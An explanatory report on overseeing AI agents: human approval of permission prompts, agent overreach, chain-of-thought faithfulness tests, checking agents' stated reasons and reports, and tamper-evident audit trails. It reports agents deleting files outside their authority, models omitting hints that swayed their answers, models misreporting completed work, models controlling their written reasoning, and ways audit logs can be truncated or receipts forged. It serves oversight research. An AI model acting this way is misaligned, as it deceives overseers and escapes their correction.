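### How little people catch

Anthropic's comparison of its checker with human testers is the largest test of whether people notice a bad command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the checker blocked 937 of the same ones (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate did not change.

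Anthropic sells the checker, so it had an interest in the result. The testers had little to lose in a test environment and might have looked harder at commands on their own projects. Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%, since people who click without reading probably reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. But even 17% is very low, so long sessions can't explain most of the misses.

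Adding a human check to the model's would have helped little here, because the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands the model missed. Reviewers who saw only one prompt a day might do better.

The checker's 89% is compatible with the much higher miss rates that Yang and colleagues measured. Most of the out-of-scope actions in their tests broke limits that nobody had written down, whereas a command that wipes a disk looks dangerous whoever runs it. The 89% is good evidence that the checker detects obvious danger better than hurried people do, but not that it can identify what authority the principal granted.

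In everyday use, Anthropic's customers approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reader would approve most of them too, and the high rate does not prove carelessness. Customers reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. Many actions never produce a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, so an auditor of those sessions would find only that the user had chosen not to be asked.

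For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these decisions and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work described reading nothing and testing the result afterwards. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

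These habits are self-reported, and Anthropic's testers were a different group. Still, 48% of people in one study said they read carefully, and under 14% in the other caught a dangerous command, so an approver's later claim that they always read the prompt is weak evidence.

Adding prompts can therefore make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and argues that beyond a certain number, extra prompts use up the attention the reviewer will need for the dangerous one.

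### How much a "yes" is worth

An auditor can put a number on this by comparing how often people approve acceptable and unacceptable actions:

L = P(approve | acceptable) / P(approve | unacceptable)

Let L be the rate at which people approve acceptable actions divided by the rate at which they approve unacceptable ones. When a person approves an action, the auditor multiplies the odds that it was acceptable by L. If L is 1, people approve both kinds of action equally often, so the approval is no evidence that the action was acceptable.

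Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Even if they approved every harmless one, L was at most 1/0.864, or about 1.16. For Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, L was about 1.7 with the short description (91.7/55.0) and 3.6 with the prompt arranged around the consequence. If an auditor starts out giving an action a 50% chance of being acceptable, an approval would raise that to at most 54% on Anthropic's figures, and to 63% or 78% on Hossain and colleagues' figures. The studies used different tasks and people, so the prompts don't explain the whole difference. But an operator who offers an approval as evidence that an action was acceptable should be able to give a figure like this for its own prompts.

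### Whether the person wanted it

People can understand a request and still approve something they never asked for. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied this with 113 people who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's goals required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those goals, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

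One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

| | Every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
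| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than those with model review. The 14.5-point difference was not statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Under model review, the model had access to the assigned task and could identify the seven overreach actions as going beyond it, so it referred them all to the participants. The participants approved nearly half of them, so the 14.5-point difference also doesn't compare people's decisions with a model's.

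The rules did so little because 114 of the 140 rules were "ask". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Every private-information action that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without blocking any acceptable action. But the participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for that category.

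Yan's experiment can't show why this group approved more when prompted. Some participants who would have refused had already chosen "never" and saw no prompt, but the approval rate would still be 58% if those automatic blocks counted as refusals. The experiment also used a scripted day with no real money or data at stake, and Yan assigned the last participants to the own-rules group without randomising. The result was similar among the first, randomised participants, though only 16 of them had set their own rules.

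The participants' earlier answers are more direct evidence of what they wanted. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, someone said "never" to an action, later set the rule for that category to "ask", and then saw a prompt for it. They approved 24 of the 56. Some may have reconsidered once they saw the details, and others may have clicked without thinking, but the record doesn't distinguish between the two.

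At least some of the approvals were deliberate, though. Depending on the group, 84% to 100% of those asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% to 48% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may actually want the insurance. As the principal, they can extend the assistant's authority, so their approval can authorise an action that was previously out of scope. This only works if the prompt shows them what they are adding.

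Alex could not do the same for Nadia's files because he had no authority over them. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) raises the general question of whose consent should govern an agent's effects on people who never dealt with it.

### Whether a habitual "yes" should count

There is a reasonable case for holding people to approvals they gave out of habit. If careless approvals did not count, anyone could disown a decision that turned out badly. A merchant who receives Marta's approval cannot know whether she read the prompt. Anthropic takes this position in its Claude Code documentation, which makes users responsible for reviewing commands before approving them.

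Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) go further in one respect, arguing in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a principal must answer for what an agent does even without being at fault, because the principal could have taken precautions beforehand. In their example, a research-group leader's agent handles dozens of messages an hour and forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She has to answer for this even though she could not have checked every message.

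But they base her responsibility on how she set up and supervised the agent, not on whether she approved each action, and they hold that token oversight does not fulfil her duty. On this view, approvals alone, however many, would neither excuse her nor show that she had supervised the agent.

Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated "allow" clicks are not by themselves evidence that the user wants the system to make the same decision in future, because a click may reflect fatigue or a deadline. If a product learns a user's preferences from past approvals, a tired user could end up giving it a standing permission without meaning to.

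The objection is even stronger when an operator uses an approval to shift blame onto the person who gave it. The operator decides how many prompts people see and what the prompts show. If it asks someone to approve a hundred one-line commands a day, it can predict that they will miss most of the dangerous ones. Blaming the approver would then be another form of what Crawford called accountability laundering, with a person taking the blame in place of the algorithm.

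A similar problem arises in European Union payment law when a customer denies having authorised a payment. The provider must prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment properly. Even then, the recorded use of a card or app "shall in itself not necessarily be sufficient" to prove that the customer authorised the payment or was grossly negligent. Clifford Chance expects replacement rules to apply from about the first half of 2028 (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026). The present rule covers only payments, but its reasoning applies to other approvals, because the company that designs the prompt and keeps the log can best produce better evidence.

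The two sides disagree less if they separate permission from blame. Alex permitted the deletion, however carelessly he clicked, so an account of the agent's authority should name him. How much blame he deserves depends mostly on the prompt. If it listed Nadia as the owner of the files and he had time to read it, he has little excuse. If it showed only "rm -r experiments/auth-41*", his click proves that he let the command run, but not that he chose to delete her work, and the operator should answer for a prompt that didn't tell him whose files they were.

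## Checking the reasons an agent gives

The prompt on Alex's screen contained only a command. Suppose the coding agent had added a reason: "These are stale files from your finished experiments." A model's stated reason for its own decision or action is a *rationale*. This one is partly false because some of the files were Nadia's, which anyone with the file records can show. It may also misdescribe how the agent made the decision, since the agent might have deleted whatever matched a name pattern, regardless of age or ownership. A rationale is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the decision. Reading a rationale isn't enough to tell whether it is faithful, because a language model can write an equally fluent reason either way.

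Most recent models also write a *chain of thought*, working text they produce before answering or acting. It looks like a record of how the model reached its decision, and researchers have spent several years testing whether it is one.

### Planting a hint

In the standard test, the researcher introduces a known influence on the model's answer. For example, a model answers a multiple-choice question and picks B. The researcher asks again with a hint added, such as a note that a professor favours C. If the model now picks C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers for which the hint is mentioned.

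In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that hints of this kind swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. Lanham and colleagues instead cut short or corrupted the written reasoning to see whether the answer changed, which depended heavily on the task. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers the hint had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

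Young repeated the test with the same six kinds of hint on 12 models whose weights are public. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 of the 41,832 runs. The faithfulness rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. Hints that push a model towards agreeing with someone's opinion had one of the lowest rates, at 53.9%. Leaving out this influence is a serious problem in an agent's explanation, because an agent often has to guess what its user would like.

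The newer figures are mostly higher, but they depend on who or what does the grading. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the overall rates differed by as much as 12.9 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

The rate of acknowledgement depends even more on which text the reader checks. In a keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a keyword count can't show that, since a short answer leaves out most of the working anyway. An affected person usually gets only the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels: the model's internal computation, its raw reasoning text, a processed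 summary of that text, and the explanation in the user's interface. Each step from one level to the next can lose or distort information. For example, a summary may drop the model's hesitation and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

The hint test also catches only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe two others. A model may need to write text to reach its answer even though the words don't reflect its calculation. Researchers test for this by altering the text and checking whether performance drops. A model may also encode information in its exact wording, and a paraphrase would destroy that information. Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports tests for all three.

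If a model can use a hint only by working through several steps, it may have to write those steps down, which would make the hint hard to leave out of its written reasoning. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports that this pattern generally held across 11 models. However, across five families of hints, it found no correlation between how much a model needed its written reasoning and how often it mentioned the hint. Decisions about authority may also not need many steps. An agent can probably get from "the user wants old files gone" to a delete command in one step.

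These experiments mostly use exam questions, but *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites evidence that agents' plans and their reasons for using a tool can also be justifications after the fact.

### Newer models and the chain of thought

A better model does not necessarily write more revealing reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra respects restrictions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that its chain of thought reveals less. Much of the decline came from shorter or empty chains of thought. In two tests, one on health questions and one on destructive actions, the gap remained even when the chains were equally long. A planted cue shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave "an independent-looking rationale". In the health test, however, Astra's final answers cited the cue more often than Sol's did, even though its chain of thought was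 less revealing.

Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought when asked. When a prompt told it to think about anything except the question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the correct answer. OpenAI measured how often models followed such instructions in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. These results don't show that a model would disguise its reasoning unprompted, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. Still, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

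### What a rationale is good for

There is also evidence in favour of rationales. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They gave an observer, itself a model, one case and the answer to it, such as a patient's details and a diagnosis. The observer then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If A₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it, the measure is

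gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

An observer that improved from 70% to 78%, for example, would have a gain of 0.08/0.30, or about 27% of the possible improvement.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations of the same answers by other models helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that a model has access to some information about itself that outsiders lack. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five observers. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. It chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

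A rationale is therefore useful as a claim to test. If the agent deleted Nadia's files because they were stale, it should leave fresh files alone, and an auditor can check this by rerunning the task with fresh files. But deleting the fresh files wouldn't prove the stated reason false, because there may be a second sufficient reason, as in the denials that Arunkumar V studied. The agent might delete the fresh files because their names matched, even though staleness would also have been enough.

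Such tests take time, but judging the prose directly is unreliable. Li and colleagues had a jury of three models mark security analyses, giving it the code, the reasoning and the correct answer. The jury agreed exactly with human reviewers on 42% of one model's analyses, while marking every analysis "correct" would have matched the reviewers on 53%. Across the three models tested, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

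### Treating the reasons as claims

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, avoid judging prose by having the agent fill in a form before each action. A server outside the agent's control compares the entries with facts it already holds:

| The agent declares | The server compares this with | If it doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Its purpose | The stored record of the user's request | Deny |
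| The tool and the resource | The list of approved tools and the actual call | Deny |
| Limits, such as an amount or a destination | The actual call and the grant | Deny |
| The policy rule it relies on | The rules now in force | Deny |
| The risk | The server's own rating | Review if understated |
| Any untrusted material it read | The server's record of its sources | Deny if omitted |
| Its uncertainty | Nothing | Review if high |

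Missing evidence leads to review, whether the agent left out an entry or the server can't find the fact to compare an entry with. The form allows a free-text summary, but the summary doesn't affect permission. A declaration of low uncertainty doesn't affect permission either, because the server can't confirm the declaration.

The server then combines this result with those of two other checks, the ordinary authorisation rules (d₀) and any controls on the action's effects (d_X). If d_E is the result of checking the form, and Allow < Review < Deny, the final decision is

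d = max(d₀, d_E, d_X).

As with the refund agent's token and rules, the strictest result applies, so a good explanation never gives the agent more authority. An action sent for review becomes a draft. The design requires the server to check everything again before an approval takes effect, because the grant may have changed in the meantime.

For amounts, the design applies a simple rule:

actual amount ≤ declared amount ≤ granted amount.

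Suppose Marta's trip agent has her $600 grant and has spent nothing. It wants to book a hotel room and declares that it will spend up to $200:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Actual amount in the call | $180 | $240 |
| Declared amount | $200 | $200 |
| Granted amount | $600 | $600 |
| Actual ≤ declared | 180 ≤ 200: true | 240 ≤ 200: false |
| Declared ≤ granted | 200 ≤ 600: true | 200 ≤ 600: true |
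| Result of the amount check | Match | Deny |

The first booking can go ahead if the other entries match and no other check blocks it. The server denies the second because the agent's description doesn't match its action, even though $240 is well within Marta's grant. The agent also can't avoid a denial by declaring $700, since that exceeds the grant. If it declares no amount, the booking goes to review.

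The granted amount has to be whatever remains of Marta's budget, so after her $410 flight it would be $190.

### What the evaluation shows

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 test scenarios, with 17 versions of each of eight kinds of task, such as creating an expense or exporting records. In 96 scenarios, something on the form or in the call contradicted a fact held by the server, and the full check allowed none of these. It also sent all 32 scenarios with missing or doubtful evidence to review, and gave the expected result in the eight where everything matched.

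Weaker versions of the check show that a written reason alone offers little protection. When the server accepted any non-empty justification, it allowed 62.5% of the 96 contradictions and stopped the rest only because high-risk tools required review anyway. Requiring a properly completed form reduced this to 57.3%, and comparing the form with the tool, resource, operation and amounts in the actual call reduced it to 36.5%. The server caught the remaining contradictions only when it also checked its own records of the request, the policy and the sources the agent had read.

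The perfect score shows that the program follows its specification on these cases, but not that the specification covers the ways real agents go wrong. Zhu and Wang derived both the program and the expected results from the same rules, so any kind of mistake they didn't think of would be missing from both. The scenarios also contain no adaptive attackers, and the stored record of each request is correct by design. In practice, a person or program has to turn a request like "clean up my old experiments" into that record. If the record leaves out the limit to Alex's files, a form that leaves it out too will still match it.

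Zhu and Wang also tested whether real models could complete the form. In July 2026 they gave four hosted models 12 invented tasks, with all the necessary facts in the prompt. They later ran the saved forms through the current version of the checker and counted how often its decision was the one specified for the task:

| | Expected decision |
|---|---|
| First attempt | 70 of 96 (73%) |
| Second attempt, after feedback from the checker | 65 of 96 (68%) |
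| Repair of a deliberately faulty form | 17 of 32 (53%) |

Feedback did not help overall. Many of the failures were unrelated to authority. Of 224 attempts, 43 produced a reply the software couldn't read and 21 got no reply from the provider. Of the 64 first and second attempts that should have ended in denial, none ended in permission. An unreadable form goes to review, so these failures are likely to cause delays and give human reviewers more work. The study involved no human participants, so it can't show how well reviewers would handle that work. Both authors are affiliated with Accentrust, which maintains related software, and they have not released the code.

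The server could compare the call with the grant directly, without the agent's claims. In a further test with 12 attacks from a public benchmark, the claims contributed nothing, because the form described each call truthfully and the server's record of the user's actual task exposed the attack. Existing controls had already held all 12 for review, and the new check denied them instead. The claims matter when the agent's description doesn't match its action, as in Marta's $240 booking. Such a mismatch can reveal that the agent is confused or has been manipulated, though stopping Marta's booking would block something she had authorised.

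### Checking what the agent says it did

An agent's statements after it has acted can be false in simpler ways. In coding tasks that OpenAI chose because models are prone to misreport their work on them, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading final reports four times as often as Astra. The false statements included claims to have completed actions or checked results.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, proposes testing such statements against signed receipts. The key point is that the model only requests a tool, while separate software, the runtime, operates it:

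1. The runtime carries out the call and records the tool, the time, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and some key facts.
2. It signs this receipt with a key that the model does not hold.
3. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, and writes its report. It labels each statement as something it observed or inferred, and cites the receipt behind it.
4. A checker verifies the signature and compares the statements with the receipt.

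If an agent reports five emails from Alice but the receipt records three, the checker flags the number. If the agent cites a search that never took place, there is no receipt for it.

Yue's agent told her that it had saved her rule to its memory. She could check that claim with a receipt, because saving the rule requires a tool call that writes to a file. She couldn't check the agent's statement "Yes, I remember" this way, because it doesn't involve a tool call.

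Basu tested the method on 1,800 invented reports in four languages. Of these, 1,200 contained a planted error, with 200 of each type:

| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as an observation | 82.3% |
| A source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

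The checker also raised a false alarm on 4% of the 600 error-free reports. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, although the six rates in the table average 87%. Both figures are for planted errors, and real ones may be subtler. Detecting an inference also depends partly on whether the model labels it honestly.

A receipt confirms what a tool returned, but the tool may have returned something false, and the agent may have reasoned badly from it. The signature as Basu prints it also doesn't cover the number of results or the key facts, so someone could change those without invalidating it. An auditor with the original output could still catch the change by recomputing the output's hash and recounting the results. Anyone who can verify this type of signature can also forge it, so a receipt meant to convince an outsider later needs a different type of signature.

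### Whether the motive matters

Nadia could object that these checks leave out what she most wants to know. If a colleague had deleted her files, she would ask whether it was a mistake, carelessness or spite, and she would treat the colleague differently depending on the answer. She can't learn this about the agent from a form that lists a purpose, a resource and a limit.

But the question of authority can be settled without knowing the agent's real reason. Alex had no authority over her files, so deleting them was unauthorised whatever the reason. If every file had been his and within his request, a strange reason would not have made the deletion unauthorised. Zhu and Wang similarly consider their form useful "even when it is not faithful introspection".

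In agency law, a human agent's actual authority depends partly on what the agent believes. That belief must be reasonable given what the principal conveyed, and Alex's instructions are on record, so its reasonableness can be checked against them. Permission limited by purpose is harder to check, as when an agent may read someone's medical file only to book an appointment. Even then, an auditor can examine where the information went and whether it was needed for the booking.

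Motive matters more for blame and for preventing a repeat. If the agent mixed up two owners, clearer file records might be enough, but an agent that ignored ownership whenever ownership got in its way would need retraining or replacement. OpenAI acknowledges that people can't always tell from actions alone whether a mistake was honest or deliberate, as when a model does badly on a test on purpose. The operator could investigate by rerunning the agent repeatedly, as it would to test a permission checker. Nadia is entitled to ask for the results, including how uncertain they are, and the agent's own explanation can't replace them.

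## Keeping an audit trail that others can verify

The operator can rerun the agent for Nadia only if somebody stored the request, the instructions and the file listing that the agent had on the day. An *audit trail* is the ordered collection of grants, decisions and actions that makes later checks like this possible. Nadia has reason to distrust an audit trail, because somebody may have changed it or it may leave something out.

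### What a verdict needs

Nian and colleagues write the result of an audit as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ),

with one part for each of the auditor's five questions: the action (s), its context (c), compliance with a policy (ν), responsibility (r) and the integrity of the record (σ). An auditor can fill in each part only if the trail has a matching property:

| Property | What the auditor must be able to find | How Nadia's audit could fail |
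|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it | The log lists 14 calls to a file tool but not which files |
| Lifecycle coverage | The whole run, including refusals, retries and handovers | The log omits that the checker blocked the first attempt |
| Policy checkability | Every fact that the rule depends on | The log doesn't give the owner of each file |
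| Responsibility attribution | The full chain from the principal to the tool | The log names a subagent but not Alex |
| Evidence integrity | Protection against later changes | The log is an ordinary file that Alex can edit |

Any of these can fail while the other four hold. A log can list every action and still be useless because each entry records only that the agent called a tool. Gaps in the run are harder to notice, because a missing approval may mean that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. Markers at the start and end of each phase might distinguish the two cases, but Nian and colleagues regard the problem as open.

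They also state formally when a missing field makes a rule undecidable. Let F_π be the set of fields that a policy π depends on, and F the set of fields that the trail preserves across all the relevant entries. An auditor can decide from the trail whether the agent complied only if

F_π ⊆ F.

Suppose an agent may delete only files belonging to the person who asked. Checking that rule requires two fields, F_π = {requester, owner}. If the log stores the requester, command, file path and time but not the owner, the rule is undecidable for all 14 files. Recording more deletions in the same format would not help. Later analysis may not help either, because deleting a file normally deletes the record of who owned it. A backup might still show the owner, but an operator shouldn't count on that. The log's designer therefore has to start from the rules that somebody may want to check later.

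The result covers only rules that a program can check, not the meaning of a phrase such as "old experiments".

### What to record

A useful decision record answers the questions that an affected person is likely to ask:

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Run identifier and entry number | Which job was this part of, and is the entry before it missing? |
| Principal, agent session and account | Who was the agent acting for, and which agent was it? |
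| Grant, with its version and expiry | Who gave it this authority, and was the grant still in force? |
| Complete action, with every argument and target | What exactly did it try to do? |
| Facts behind the decision, with their sources | Which fact should I challenge? |
| Rule or model version, or the person and the prompt they saw | What or who permitted it? |
| Decision: allowed, blocked, sent to a person, or review failed | Did anyone actually permit it? |
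| Link to earlier attempts | Did the agent try again after a block? |
| Times of the request, decision and action | Did the permission come first? |
| Outcome, in a later entry | Did the action really happen? |
| Hash of the previous entry, and a signature | Has anyone changed this since? |

The second row has three parts because one name is often not enough. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for systems that check agents' actions, distinguishes the human principal, the service account whose credentials the agent uses, and the particular agent session. If Alex's agent ran under an account that the whole team shares, the account name alone would not distinguish him from his colleagues.

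### Detecting changes

The most common hash function, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into a 32-byte fingerprint. A tiny change to the text gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on the entry and on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the entry, H the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of text. A toy function that anyone can calculate by hand shows how this works. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the amount of the refund, and keep the last two digits. The shop with the refund agent starts from 11 and records refunds of $80, $130 and $60. The second refund needed a manager's approval, because it was over $100, and never got it. Somebody later changes it to $90 to hide this:

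| Refund | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 11 × 7 + 80 = 157, so 57 | 57 |
| $130, changed to $90 | 57 × 7 + 130 = 529, so 29 | 57 × 7 + 90 = 489, so 89 |
| $60 | 29 × 7 + 60 = 263, so 63 | 89 × 7 + 60 = 683, so 83 |

If the culprit changes only the amount, a checker calculates 89 for the second entry but finds 29. If the culprit also replaces 29 with 89, the third entry no longer matches. Recalculating the whole chain makes it consistent again, but it then ends in 83 instead of 63, so anyone who noted the original ending can see that something changed. The protection therefore depends on somebody outside the shop holding the last fingerprint. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) acknowledges this limit in a system that checks agents' tool calls. A privileged user who rewrites the entire log will escape detection unless an outsider has the latest hash.

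The toy function is too weak for real use because changing $130 to $30 would leave all three fingerprints unchanged. A real hash function has to make such substitutes impossible to find in practice.

A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for a record. If the shop signs the fingerprint 63 and gives it to a customer, it would contradict itself by later producing a chain of the same three entries ending in 83. A late signature is worth less, because signing a log in June does not show that nobody edited it in May.

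To check a chain, the customer needs all of its entries. A Merkle tree lets her check one entry without seeing the others. Suppose the log has four entries, with hashes A, B, C and D. The shop hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D to get CD, and then AB and CD to get a single hash called the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the shop gives the customer D and AB. She then:

1. hashes her own entry to get C;
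2. hashes C and D together to get CD;
3. hashes AB and CD together and compares the result with the published root.

An *inclusion proof* shows that a particular entry is in the log. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. In *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), a proof for a log of 10,000 entries took 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. A similar proof, called a *consistency proof*, shows that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged.

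The customer also has to know that everyone else sees the same root. If independent witnesses sign each root in a public log, the log's operator can't show her one history and an auditor another. The log also records when it received each entry. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) relies on that time when someone has stolen a signing key, because the thief can backdate a receipt but can't change the time the log recorded.

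| Method | What it proves | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | This content matches the fingerprint | Anyone who got the fingerprint from a source they trust |
| Hash chain | Nobody has altered, removed or reordered entries before a known fingerprint | Anyone with the entries and an independent copy of that fingerprint |
| Signature | The holder of a key signed exactly this content | Anyone with the public key |
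| Inclusion proof | This entry is in the log with this root | Anyone with the entry and the root |
| Public log | The entry existed by a certain time, and everyone sees the same history | Anyone who trusts that the witnesses are independent |

### Signed records that contradict each other

A record can pass all of these checks and still be wrong or disagree with another record. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested a system that logs permission decisions for Claude Code and Codex and later issues signed receipts for them, each copying several fields from a log entry. Zhou made receipts with valid signatures in which one field contradicted the entry. The system's verifier accepted five of them, with contradictions in the decision, the tool, the time, the reason or the rule that applied. It had confirmed that the signature was valid and the log intact, but did not compare those fields with the log.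 The verifier gave the right answer in 8 of 13 test cases, and in all 13 after the missing comparisons were added.

Only someone with the signing key could have made these receipts, so a stranger couldn't have exploited the gap. But when the dispute is with the operator, the operator usually has that key.

Zhou found another fault that no verifier could repair. CATP converts each command to a standard form before hashing it. For Codex, it joined the parts of a command with spaces, so a command with the single argument "a b" got the same record as a command with two arguments, "a" and "b", even though the two commands printed different output. With a delete command, this fault could hide whether the agent deleted one file called "old notes" or two files called "old" and "notes". Zhou tested made-up commands and did not show that the current version of Codex sends commands in this form.

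### What a perfect chain can leave out

If the newest entries are deleted from a chain, the remaining ones are still consistent with each other. Zhou cut entries from the end of a 600-entry log, and the system's own check still accepted the log. An auditor who had kept a fingerprint of the first 400 entries could detect the loss when only 350 remained, but not when 550 did. Taking fingerprints more often leaves fewer entries exposed, but any added since the last fingerprint can still be deleted unnoticed.

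Other actions never reach the log. An agent may use a tool that bypasses the permission check, or a crash may destroy a record before the system stores it. Some software discards records by design. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, notes that Open Policy Agent, a policy engine, holds its decision logs in memory before uploading them and drops the oldest when space runs out. According to a proposed internet standard that Shaw cites, "no check of records can answer" whether every relevant action produced a record.

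An auditor therefore needs either evidence from outside the log or good reason to believe that no action could go unrecorded. Three designs are meant to provide one or the other.

### Refusing to act without a record

Shaw's design, part of the Oathpost system, adds each decision to a hash chain and waits until the database has stored it on disk before replying to the agent's software. If it can't store the decision, it returns an error. By default, the action then goes ahead, and the agent's software leaves a marker showing that the action ran without a decision. An operator who wants the stronger guarantee has to choose the "closed" setting, which makes the software refuse the action.

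Shaw ran the system five times with each of 13 faults, which crashed, froze, slowed down or cut off parts of it, and five times without a fault. A separate program logged every answer the system gave and compared its log with the chain. None of the 125,112 decisions the system returned was missing from the chain, and no request had two decision records.

A test that finds no losses might be unable to detect them. Shaw therefore changed a setting so that the database confirmed each record before it was safely on disk, then crashed the database again. Over five runs, seven decisions disappeared after the system had announced them, at least one in each run, but every chain still passed verification.

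The chain contained decisions that the agent's software never acted on. In 288 cases the system recorded a decision but failed to deliver it, and in another 4,548 it answered after the two seconds that the software normally waits. Under the closed setting, those actions would not have run. An entry showing that the system allowed a refund therefore doesn't prove that the customer received the money. In a further test through the software that agents actually use, no action under the closed setting ran without a recorded permission. However, 65 actions under the other setting appeared twice, once as approved and once as having run without a decision.

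Writing the record took about 45% of the system's time on each decision, or 12.9 of 28.6 milliseconds at low load. Each entry in a chain also has to wait for the one before it, because it needs that entry's hash. One customer organisation could make about 58 decisions a second before more than 1% of them took over half a second, though this ranged from 19 to 64 across repetitions. Four organisations with separate chains managed about three times as many as one. A slow connection to the database reduced throughput much more. With 50 milliseconds of delay in each direction, the system delivered about one decision a second when agents were requesting 30.

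The system also interrupted the operator's work, refusing nearly every request while the database was down. Refusing is probably right for payments, but a company might not want a full disk to stop an agent from reading its own calendar.

These results all come from one laptop, and Shaw built both the system and the test. The test included accidental faults but no attacks or power cuts. The design also does not protect against an operator who deliberately deletes the newest entries before an outsider has a copy of their hash.

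### Receipts from the service that was called

Figuera's starting point is that agents and their operators should not write the only record of their own conduct. In a protocol called Sello, the service that an agent calls writes the record instead. Suppose Marta's trip agent books a room:

1. The agent shows the hotel a signed token that contains Marta's public encryption key.
2. The hotel handles the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the result and the time.
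3. It encrypts the receipt so that only Marta can read it, signs it, and sends it to a public log.
4. Marta searches the log for receipts that carry a hash of her token, verifies the hotel's signature, and decrypts them.

If the agent reports one booking and Marta finds receipts for two, she has evidence of the second booking that neither the agent nor its operator could have forged or deleted. This evidence is stronger than Basu's tool receipts, which the agent's own runtime signs. In Figuera's tests, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to send it to a public log. AP2's signed merchant receipts apply a similar idea to payments.

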